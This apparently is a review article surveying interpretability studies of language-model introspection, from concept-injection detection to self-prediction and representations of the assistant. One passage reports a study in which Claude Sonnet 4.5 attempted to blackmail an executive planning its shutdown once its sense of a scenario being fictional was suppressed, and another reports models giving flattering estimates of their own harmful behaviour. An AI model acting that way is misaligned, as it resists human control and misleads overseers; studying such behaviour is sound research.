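Detection depended mostly on MLP layers. When the researchers replaced the layer 45 MLP's output with its average when nothing was injected, detection fell from 39.0 to 24.2 per cent, the largest drop for any layer. They then used a transcoder to look for features that affect the choice between "yes" and "no". The 200 features that most strongly promoted "no", which they call gates, tended to be active without an injection and to weaken as an injection grew stronger.

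Resetting the gates to the values they have without an injection lowered detection from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent, but lowered correct naming of the concept only from 57.7 to 46.2 per cent. The two abilities therefore rely on largely different mechanisms. The 200 features that most strongly promoted "yes" had no meaningful effect, so an injection seems to produce a "yes" mainly by suppressing a default "no".

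Other features, in the layers just after the injection, suppress the gates. Some of these "evidence carriers" respond to particular concepts (one for geological terms responds to "granite"), and others respond to general patterns such as interjections. Resetting all the carriers of the strongest gate roughly doubled that gate's activation. But there are hundreds of thousands of carriers, and resetting the highest-ranked ones reduced detection only modestly, so this part of the account is less certain than the part about the gates.

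The researchers also tested whether detection depends on a single direction d, such as one that promotes "yes". If an injection v worked only when d·v was above some positive threshold, two opposite injections could never both work, because:

d·(v₁ − v₂) = −d·(v₂ − v₁)

For pairs of concepts that the model detected relatively often, both opposite injections worked in 23.3 per cent of cases, compared with 3.2 per cent for pairs that it detected rarely. A single direction can't explain these results, although one direction accounted for a substantial part of the differences between concepts.

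### The role of preference training

Before assistant training, Gemma reported an injection about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there was one. To find out when this changes, the researchers tested versions of OLMo 3.1 32B saved at different stages of training. They subtracted the false-alarm rate from the detection rate, so a positive difference means the model distinguishes the two cases.

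The difference was −11.5 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers. It was +9.8 points after direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers to the same request and trains the model to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

The difference seems to depend on the comparison between answers. It was +14.4 points when the researchers ran this kind of training themselves, −13.5 when they trained only on the preferred answers, and about zero when they randomly shuffled which answer in each pair was preferred. The training data did not need to cover any particular subject.

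Later training may also stop models from reporting injections they could detect. Removing a direction involved in refusing requests raised Gemma's detection of weaker injections from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and its false alarms from 0 to 7.3 per cent.

They had even more success with a trained bias vector, which they added to one layer's MLP output on every prompt. They trained it on correct answers for 400 concepts and tested it on 100 others. Detection rose by 74.7 percentage points and detection with correct naming by 54.7 points, still without false alarms. Since the vector is the same on every trial, it can't carry information about whether a concept was injected, so it must help the network make better use of information it already computes. The network may partly use a different route to do this, since the strongest gate contributed less when the vector was present.

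### Finding the changed position

These results rely on a language model to grade free-form answers and on a transcoder that only approximates the network. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) avoids both. The researchers give a model ten labelled words and either inject a concept at one of them or change nothing. The model must answer with the label of that word, or with "none" if nothing was changed. The researchers read the answer from the scores for the first output token, so the model can't use its own earlier output as a clue.

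They scale the injection to the length of the original activation:

h′ = h + α‖h‖v

Here v has length one and α is 3, 6 or 5, depending on the model. The injected vector is thus several times as long as the activation it changes, and it enters at one of the first four layers. These are the results in per cent, averaged over six ways of labelling the words:

| | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
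|---|---|---|---|
| Injection: correct position | 54.5 | 44.3 | 66.0 |
| Injection: "none" | 37.7 | 25.3 | 23.8 |
| No injection: names a position (false alarm) | 10.6 | 37.2 | 12.2 |
| Injection, gate heads reset: "none" | 81.5 | 60.7 | 80.7 |

When Qwen and Gemma named a position after an injection, they were right about 87 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for Llama and 10 per cent for random guessing. But all three models gave false alarms, unlike the larger models in the free-form tests. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama named a position in 26 of 30 trials without an injection. Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best in preliminary tests, so the accuracies would be lower for ordinary concepts.

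The gate heads in the table are 32 attention heads in the middle layers. Zou and colleagues searched for the set of heads that most affected whether the model named a position. Resetting these heads to their values without an injection made the model answer "none" much more often. Copying their values from an injected run into an unchanged one made the model name a position more often, for example 62.6 per cent of the time instead of 12.2 per cent in Gemma. The search selected heads for these effects, but the heads also worked on new concepts and words, and with labels that the search had not used.

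One or two "router heads" in a later layer affect which position the model names. They attend to the token just after the changed word. When Zou and colleagues redirected this attention to another position, the models named that position in 63, 70 and 36 per cent of trials, in the order of the table.

Another test combined gate-head values from an injection at one position with router-head values from an injection at another. The models named the router heads' position in 38 to 40 per cent of trials and the gate heads' position in at most 5 per cent. With the gate heads reset, supplying the router heads' values from an injected run did not restore the reports, and 54 to 76 per cent of answers were still "none". Information about the position is not enough to make the model report it. Zou and colleagues take this as indirect evidence for Lindsey's fourth criterion, since the model doesn't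 translate the injection directly into an answer.

### A general shift towards "yes"

An injection could make a model answer "yes" to any question. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B by measuring how far an injection moved the model towards "yes":

shift = (score of "yes" − score of "no") with the injection − the same difference without it

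At the strongest setting, the shift was 3.19 for the question about an injected thought and 3.22 for questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The two shifts were almost identical across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, so the "yes" scores are no evidence that this model detects injections. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports the same for other small models.

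The objection doesn't apply to the large models. Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose answer is "no", and injections did not make "yes" more common. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found little general shift toward "yes" in Qwen3 235B or Llama 3.1 405B. They found a narrower shift when they kept the explanation of the experiment but changed the question. At many layers, Qwen reported an injection in another model as often as in itself.

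At the layers where this problem was smallest, false claims were still common. At one setting, Qwen said 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16 per cent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect concepts injected into it more often than it made either false claim, so the effect is probably real at those layers, but smaller than the raw detection rates.

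A better reply to the objection is to ask a question that can't be answered with "yes". Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked Llama 3.1 8B which sentence it was. The model was right up to 88 per cent of the time, and it identified the stronger of two injections up to 83 per cent of the time. Both abilities disappeared when the injection came after the early layers. The model thus has usable information about where an injection occurred, even though its answers to the yes-or-no question don't show it. The objection also doesn't apply to the test with ten labelled words, which can't be answered with "yes" either.

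### Unusual activations or unusual text

In Lindsey's experiment, a model could answer correctly by detecting that something was odd, even if it couldn't tell a change to its activations from an odd prompt. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials to test whether models can tell the two apart. In these trials, they injected nothing and instead prompted the model to be obsessed with a concept and mention it in every response.

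When Gemma 3 27B could choose only between an injection and no injection, it reported an injection in 10.9 per cent of real injections and in 48.5 per cent of trials with the obsessive prompt. The researchers then added a third option, that someone had manipulated the prompt. With one wording of the question, Llama 3.1 70B gave these answers, in per cent:

| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Manipulated prompt" |
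|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1 | 11.7 | 22.3 |
| Injected a concept | 21.5 | 40.2 | 37.6 |
| Used the obsessive prompt | 55.0 | 17.3 | 27.7 |

Llama reported an injection more often after a real injection than after the obsessive prompt. But after a real injection, it chose "injection" and "manipulated prompt" about equally often, so it had little information about the kind of change. The first test, which had only two options, is harder to interpret because the obsessive prompt tells the model to bring up a concept in every response, and claiming an injected thought about that concept is an easy way to obey.

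Zou and colleagues reply that a detector for anything odd should also respond to random vectors. When they injected random directions of the same length, the models located them 0.8, 6.7 and 0 per cent of the time, and named a position no more often than without an injection. However, their main experiment used the concepts the models located best, while they did not select the random directions, so a fair comparison would use unselected concepts. In Lindsey's tests, Opus 4.1 reported random vectors in 9 of 100 trials, but only when they were much stronger than the concept vectors it reported most reliably.

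The researchers disagree partly about what should count as introspection. Zou and colleagues accept that the model may be detecting internal anomalies, and argue that doing so meets Lindsey's criteria. Singh and colleagues want evidence that the model represents its own state as a state. They describe a rule that outputs "my activations were altered" whenever an activation vector is too long. Such a rule would be no more introspective than a thermostat, even though it would detect injections reliably and meet the first three criteria.

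They suggest several kinds of stronger evidence. A representation of "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality, and the model should use it for other purposes, such as expressing less confidence. Researchers should also test it on long activations without an injection and on injections that leave the length unchanged. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that passing their three-option test would not meet this standard either.

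Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, propose a different standard, under which a process counts as introspection only if it gives more reliable information about internal states than an outsider could get with the same amount of computation or less. An outsider who has only the text can't tell whether anything was injected, but one who can read the activations could find the vectors in Zou and colleagues' study just by measuring their length. Whether these models meet the standard therefore depends on what the outsider is allowed to examine.

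### Detecting an injection but naming the wrong concept

Models often report an injection but name the wrong concept. Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 concepts into each of two large models, Qwen and Llama. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9 per cent of coherent answers and named the right concept in 13.9 per cent. The figures for Llama were 31.7 and 12.9 per cent. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, in 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

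When Qwen named a specific wrong concept, it was "apple" 74.8 per cent of the time. Qwen also gives "apple" a probability of 97 per cent when asked to name a word. Its other wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. The wrong guesses look more like default answers than signs of partial information about the concept, which should make them resemble the right answer.

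Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something happened without detecting what. In their view, a correct name comes from the injection itself, which makes the model more likely to output the concept's name. Three further experiments support this:

- They started the conversation with the concept's name as the model's own earlier reply. This raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen, but detection by at most 11.4.
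- They stopped the injection at the end of the prompt. Detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the concept much less often when the injection was in the middle or late layers.
- They measured when Qwen named a concept. Wrong names came after about 12 words, while correct ones came after 15 to 43 words on average, depending on the layer. The injection seems to need time to overcome the default answer.

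In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) present evidence that models have some information about the content of injected concepts. They injected concepts only into the earlier part of a conversation, so the injection was no longer active when a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model answered. The model normally denied any injection, although the logit lens showed signs of detection that faded in the last layers. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, detection rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

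They also measured how much information the model's answers gave about which of nine concepts they had injected. The answers gave 0.61 bits, or 1.05 bits with the document. One bit is enough to halve the number of candidates, while identifying one of nine equally likely concepts takes log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits.

Lederman and Mahowald reply that the effects of an injection can persist after it ends, so the model may remain more likely to name the concept without recognising that it was injected. The findings on Gemma suggest a middle position, since its mechanisms for detecting an injection and naming the concept overlap, but only weakly. Correctly naming the concept is therefore weaker evidence of self-knowledge than correctly detecting the injection.

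### From injected to ordinary states

A model that can report an injected concept may not be able to report one that it activated itself in an ordinary conversation. A reply to Lindsey on the forum LessWrong, *response to introspective awareness research*, objects that an injection is foreign to the model's normal processing, so detecting one shows only that the model can detect anomalies. Lindsey says it is unclear how the results carry over to natural conditions.

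The text a model reads determines its ordinary internal states, so researchers can change those states only by changing the text or intervening on the activations. This makes reports of ordinary states hard to test, because any correct report might come from the text alone.

Singh and colleagues found this problem in two studies of ordinary states. In one, Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups by a property of a model's activations, showed the model labelled examples, and asked it to label new sentences. The model did better than chance, but a probe that used only the word vectors from before the first layer did at least as well. When Singh and colleagues used an arbitrary direction unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models did little better than they would have by always choosing the most common label.

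The other study asked models to predict how strongly their activations favoured a learned fact when the prompt contradicted it. Llama 3 70B chose the correct level out of three 46 per cent of the time. A probe given only the subject's name and the false answer was right 50 per cent of the time.

One of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to ordinary use. The researchers put an unlikely word, such as "bread", into the model's reply, then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 normally answered that it was an accident. When the researchers had also injected "bread" into the activations before the reply, the model more often answered that it had meant to say the word, and made up a reason. Injecting an unrelated concept, or injecting "bread" after the reply, had less effect.

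The answer therefore depends partly on what the model represented before the reply. This is evidence that the model uses earlier activations to judge whether an output was its own, which it may also need to do without injections. But the experiment changes those activations artificially, and in an ordinary conversation the model could reach the same answer by estimating from the text how likely the word was. Injection worked best at an earlier layer than in the detection experiment, so the two abilities probably use different mechanisms.

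Lindsey also found that models can activate a concept on request. When told to think about aquariums while copying an unrelated sentence, Opus 4.1 represented aquariums more strongly than when told not to think about them. Such an instruction produces a known state without an injection, but it can't replace injection in a test of self-reports, because a model that later answers "aquariums" may only be repeating the prompt.

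## How models represent the assistant and their own abilities

When a chatbot outputs "My name is Qwen", the word "my" could refer to the network that computed the sentence, or to a character whose lines the network has learned to write. Concept injection can't determine which, because it tests a model's reports of a temporary state. Researchers have therefore looked for a lasting representation of the assistant and compared it with how models represent other people and characters.

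### The assistant among other characters

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) compared the assistant with 275 other characters, from editors and consultants to ghosts and hive minds. They told Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play each character and answer 240 questions, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. A character's vector is the average middle-layer activation over the answers that fitted the role. They computed the assistant's vector the same way, using instructions such as "Respond as yourself".

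They then looked for the directions along which the characters differ most. In all three models, the main direction had characters such as bards and ghosts towards one end, and reviewers and consultants towards the other. The assistant lay close to this second end. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the two most extreme characters, it was only 0.03 from the edge, compared with 0.27 to 0.50 on the next nine directions. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as:

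axis = average activation as the assistant − average activation in other roles

Moving activations along this axis changed who the model claimed to be. When the researchers told Qwen to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally gave its real name and maker. When they pushed its activations away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Its real name and maker had not changed, so the axis affects which character is speaking and doesn't track facts about the network.

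Much of the axis also exists before assistant training. Lu and colleagues added it to the activations of two base models, which have had no such training, as the models completed sentences beginning "My job is to". The models wrote more often about supportive professions such as therapy and consulting, and less often about religious purposes. Assistant training apparently draws on helpful human types that the base model already represents, and adds associations such as being an AI.

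The model's position on the axis also depends on the conversation. It stayed near the assistant end when users wanted help with code or writing, and moved away when they described emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature. This complicates research on self-reports, because asking about the model's own processes can change which character the model plays when it answers.

### Emotions of the present speaker

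A model might still represent some facts about the assistant in a special way. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions, averaged the activations from the stories for each emotion, and subtracted the average over all emotions from each result.

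The resulting vectors affect the model's choices. The researchers asked it to choose between pairs of activities and converted its choices into chess-style ratings. For example, formatting data scored 1,374 and helping someone defraud elderly people scored 583. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity's description raised the activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

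To see whose emotions such vectors represent, Sofroniew and colleagues generated conversations in which the user and the assistant had different, randomly chosen emotions. They computed separate vectors for each speaker's emotion during each speaker's turns, and found two sets of directions:

| | During the assistant's turn | During the user's turn |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's emotion | present speaker | other speaker |
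| User's emotion | other speaker | present speaker |

The vector for an angry assistant during its own turn was very similar to the vector for an angry user during the user's turn. The "present speaker" and "other speaker" vectors for the same emotion were almost at right angles. When the researchers renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2", the directions were nearly the same, so none of them is specific to the assistant.

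Researchers also searched for an emotional state that lasts through a conversation even when the speaker hides it. A classifier identified hidden emotions in test dialogues 76 per cent of the time, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing among 15 emotions. But in ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the generated dialogues. The model may store a lasting state nonlinearly, or retrieve it through attention when needed. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects that the emotion vectors change the model's output without reorganising attention, decision speed and motivation as emotions do in animals. This objection is about whether the word "emotion" applies, and doesn't affect the finding that the vectors aren't specific to the assistant.

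### Slots for the current and previous character

Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, found a similar arrangement for character traits. They gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight people, each with one of 15 traits, and trained a probe to predict from each activation the traits of everyone described so far. The probe combines several linear classifiers, called slots:

prediction = softmax(α₁W₁h + α₂W₂h + … + αₖWₖh)

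Here h is the activation and each matrix W is one slot's classifier. The weights α add up to one, and a small router for each person computes them from h. The probe was right 29.7 per cent of the time with one slot, 47.0 per cent with two and 56.3 per cent with four. One slot specialised in the person the text was describing and another in the previous person, and the two used almost unrelated directions for the same trait.

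In "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", the activations at Bob's sentence also contain a previous-person slot, which holds the information that the previous person is tall. Patching and steering experiments showed that the model uses this slot to answer who came after Alice and to detect that two consecutive people have opposite traits. To answer whether anyone is tall or what the tall person is called, it instead retrieves the information from Alice's own sentence.

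This limit may explain why many models misread "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", where "food" belongs to two relations. Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance on questions about such sentences, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro usually answered correctly.

Bogdan and Lindsey then had the user and the assistant take turns describing people, and found the same two slots. In one version, each speaker also described itself, as in the assistant's "Me: I wake at dawn without alarms". The model represented these traits the same way it represented other people's. The same was true of Llama 3.3 70B and a larger Qwen model.

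However, the researchers inserted this self-description into the assistant's turn, and language models don't wake at dawn. A model with a concept of itself would have good reason not to apply the description to itself. The result shows only that a trait gets no special slot when the assistant's text attributes it to "me".

### Reactions that appear after assistant training

The Jacobian lens, which lists words that an activation makes a model more likely to output, gives some evidence that the assistant has a special status. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its base model.

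In one prompt, a user said they had taken Tylenol and no longer felt pain. When the dose was 8,000 milligrams, a dangerous overdose, the lens listed "unsafe" and "WARNING" for the trained model while the model was still processing the user's message. When the dose was normal, it listed "safe". For the base model, it listed words such as "pain" and "feels" at both doses. The trained model thus represents the assistant's assessment before the assistant's turn begins, even though that assessment would do little to help predict the user's words.

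Three further experiments concern the assistant's own behaviour. In the first, the prompt described the model as either Claude or one of 40 other characters, such as a demon or a poet. When the model played one of the other characters, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked high in the lens at the token that opens the assistant's turn. They did not when it played Claude, and they never did in the base model. The trained model seems to represent that it is playing a role. But Claude is itself a character, so the words may mark the role's departure from Claude without referring to the network.

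In the second experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to make choices with no agreed right answer, such as between better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then started its reply with the option it had rejected. Directly after this forced choice, "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens. The model's output showed no sign of conflict, and in 88 per cent of cases the model went on to argue for the option it had originally rejected.

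"BUT" was much weaker when the forced choice matched the model's preference, when the reply contained a factual error, and when the reply attributed an implausible choice to someone else, such as a campaigner against high living costs who wanted more expensive food. The campaigner comparison is the most useful because it suggests that the word marks a conflict with the assistant's own preferences. The signal was also much weaker in the base model, but this is harder to interpret because the preferences came from the trained model and the base model may not share them.

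In the third experiment, the models had to copy a sentence without thinking of a named concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Both models copied the sentence perfectly, but the forbidden concept appeared in the lens in nearly every trial. What differed was the other words in the lens, here as a percentage of 40 trials:

| Words in the lens | Trained model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Words beginning with "fail" | 93 | 17 |
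| "damn" | 82 | 30 |

Neither appeared when the researchers told the models to think of the concept. This looks like a reaction to having failed, but Gurnee and colleagues caution that they have not shown that the failure causes the words. The instruction not to think of the concept could produce them on its own, since people are well known to fail at this. Researchers could test this by removing the forbidden concept from the activations and checking whether the failure words also disappear.

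In these three experiments, the words show only that information is readable, because the researchers didn't test whether removing them changed the model's behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues ran this kind of test in a scenario where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. Removing the lens directions for "fictional", "fake" and related words raised attempted blackmail from 0 to 13 of 180 runs. This suggests that the model uses its representation that a scenario is artificial, but that representation is about the situation, not the model itself.

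### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Researchers can measure a model's abilities, so they can check whether a representation of those abilities is accurate. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this for factual knowledge in two Gemma 2 models. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

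They then searched sparse autoencoders for features that separate the two groups, using this score:

score = share of known names that activate the feature − share of unknown names that do

To find features that worked across all four kinds of name, the researchers ranked each feature by its lowest score among the four and picked the highest. The top feature for known names was active on LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*, while the top feature for unknown names was active on an invented player called Wilson Brown and on "20 Angry Men".

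These features affect whether a model refuses to answer. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could even make it refuse questions about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" feature made refusals slightly rarer, and in one example the model invented facts about Wilson Brown. The "unknown" feature also weakened the attention heads that normally retrieve facts about a name. Both features came from autoencoders trained on the base model, so assistant training seems to have repurposed an existing mechanism.

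The model therefore uses these features, and they are fairly general. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that the features are a form of self-knowledge, though perhaps one specific to recalling facts. But they may represent only that a name is familiar, and a model can recognize a name and still get the person's birthplace wrong.

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) separates familiarity from reliability in a family of Polish language models. A linear probe distinguished famous names from invented ones almost perfectly even in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but the reliability of answers depended on model size. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering can suppress refusals as easily as cause them, so a refusal doesn't reliably show what information a model has.

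Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, studied what a direction for refusal controls. Kazei asked models 784 questions, some about obscure facts such as the Best Actor winner at the 1968 Academy Awards, and recorded their activations just before they began to answer. Probes on these activations were better than classifiers that used only features of the question at predicting whether a model would refuse or give a wrong answer, by 16.3 percentage points for Gemma 2 2B and 7.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B.

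When Qwen's activations were pushed towards refusal on questions it had answered wrongly, most of its replies began like a refusal, typically with "As". Only about a third of these replies became real refusals, and in the rest the model went on to answer the question. Forcing the same opening without changing the activations produced real refusals at the same rate. Pushing the activations the opposite way turned most refusals into wrong answers and left correct answers intact. The direction therefore controls how the reply opens and has little effect on the knowledge behind it.

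A representation of the model's knowledge should also predict which answers will be right. In Qwen, the activations predicted this only 2.4 points better than features of the question did, a difference within the noise. In Llama 3.2 3B, the activations beat the question features by 21 to 25 points on two other collections of trivia questions, and about 81 per cent of this advantage remained when Kazei tested a probe on a different collection. Kazei points out that Llama's developers trained its model family to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently but wrongly, and that the developers of the other two models don't report doing this.

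### Predicting one's own behaviour

Another approach is to ask whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than an outsider can. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models questions such as "What would be the second character of your response?" If a model would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", the correct answer is "u".

They fine-tuned one model on 30,000 such questions about itself, and a second model on the same kind of questions about the first. On new tasks, Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. This suggests that the training examples didn't contain all the information Llama used to predict itself. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it, by 49.4 to 36.6 per cent, so the advantage doesn't come from one model being more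 capable.

Binder and colleagues next changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training data included no questions about GPT-4o's own behaviour. Where its answers changed, GPT-4o's predictions of its own behaviour matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent. The predictions partly followed the change, which could not have happened if they had come from a fixed description of the assistant.

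Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates its answer internally and then works out the requested property. This would explain why models failed to predict properties of long outputs, such as the main character of a story they would write. Singh and colleagues accept that simulation would use information an outsider lacks, but point out that it doesn't require the model to represent its own states. A model can run its usual computation for "Near the summits of Mount" without any concept of itself.

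The advantage also depends on the task. GPT-4o was slightly better than Llama at predicting whether Llama would change its answer after the user expressed doubt (76.5 to 74.5 per cent). *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, training them to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers or each other's. In both cases, the model trained to predict the other did as well as the model trained to predict itself.

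A model may also seem to have special access to itself only because it resembles itself more closely than other models do. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) notes that this similarity largely explained an apparent advantage in judging sentences, and calls for evidence about the mechanisms involved. The same problem affects *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped others predict its behaviour more than another model's explanations of those answers did. The comparison explanations always came from a different model family, so a similar model from the same family might have done just as well.

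### Descriptions of AI assistants in general

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models' descriptions of their own behaviour are about themselves in particular. They used 12 model setups and nine tests of behaviour, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure from the user. They correlated each model's predictions with its measured behaviour across different situations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation:

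| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about AI agents in general, given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

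The models' answers about themselves were no better than their answers about AI agents in general. Asking the models about themselves mainly made their answers more flattering. For harmful behaviours, they estimated their own rates to be 15 percentage points lower than those of a generic agent.

In some of the tests, the models behaved similarly, so each had little to know about itself in particular. In the test of factual ability, for example, they mostly found the same subjects hard. But in the tests that involved following a company's policies, most of the reliably measured variation was specific to each model, and the models still didn't predict themselves well. These tests require predicting a long interaction from its start, which is difficult even with good self-knowledge.

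These results don't contradict those of Binder and colleagues, whose models were trained extensively to predict their own behaviour and answered questions about short outputs. Blandfort and Pawar found that fine-tuning a model on records of its behaviour could help it predict that behaviour. But the fine-tuning also changed the behaviour, so the model's predictions partly described how it had behaved before.

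### Changing the model and changing its name

A representation of the model itself should depend on the model's actual properties and stay the same when only the name in the prompt changes. Suppose a model is good at multiplication. Researchers could fine-tune it until it multiplies badly, without ever telling it so, and look for an activation that represents its ability. They would test both versions under the model's usual name and under another model's name. A true self-representation should give these results:

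| | Usual name in the prompt | Another model's name in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | good at multiplication | good at multiplication |
| Altered model | bad at multiplication | bad at multiplication |

A representation of the character would instead change between the columns, since the prompt specifies the character. The researchers would also have to ask the model how well AI assistants multiply in general. If that answer changed as much as the model's answer about itself, the fine-tuning would have changed its beliefs about assistants, not just about itself.

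To test whether the model uses the representation, researchers could copy it from the altered model into the original and offer the original a calculator. If the model does use the representation, the original should now use the calculator more often, even for problems it can still solve without one.

Binder and colleagues ran part of this test in their experiment with changed behaviour, but they didn't vary the model's name or look for the representation inside the network. The features for known and unknown names would be good candidates for the full test. If researchers taught a model facts about Wilson Brown, the "unknown" feature should switch off for that name, whatever the prompt called the model. A familiarity detector would pass this part too, so the model would also have to represent that it now knows about Brown while another model without that training does not.
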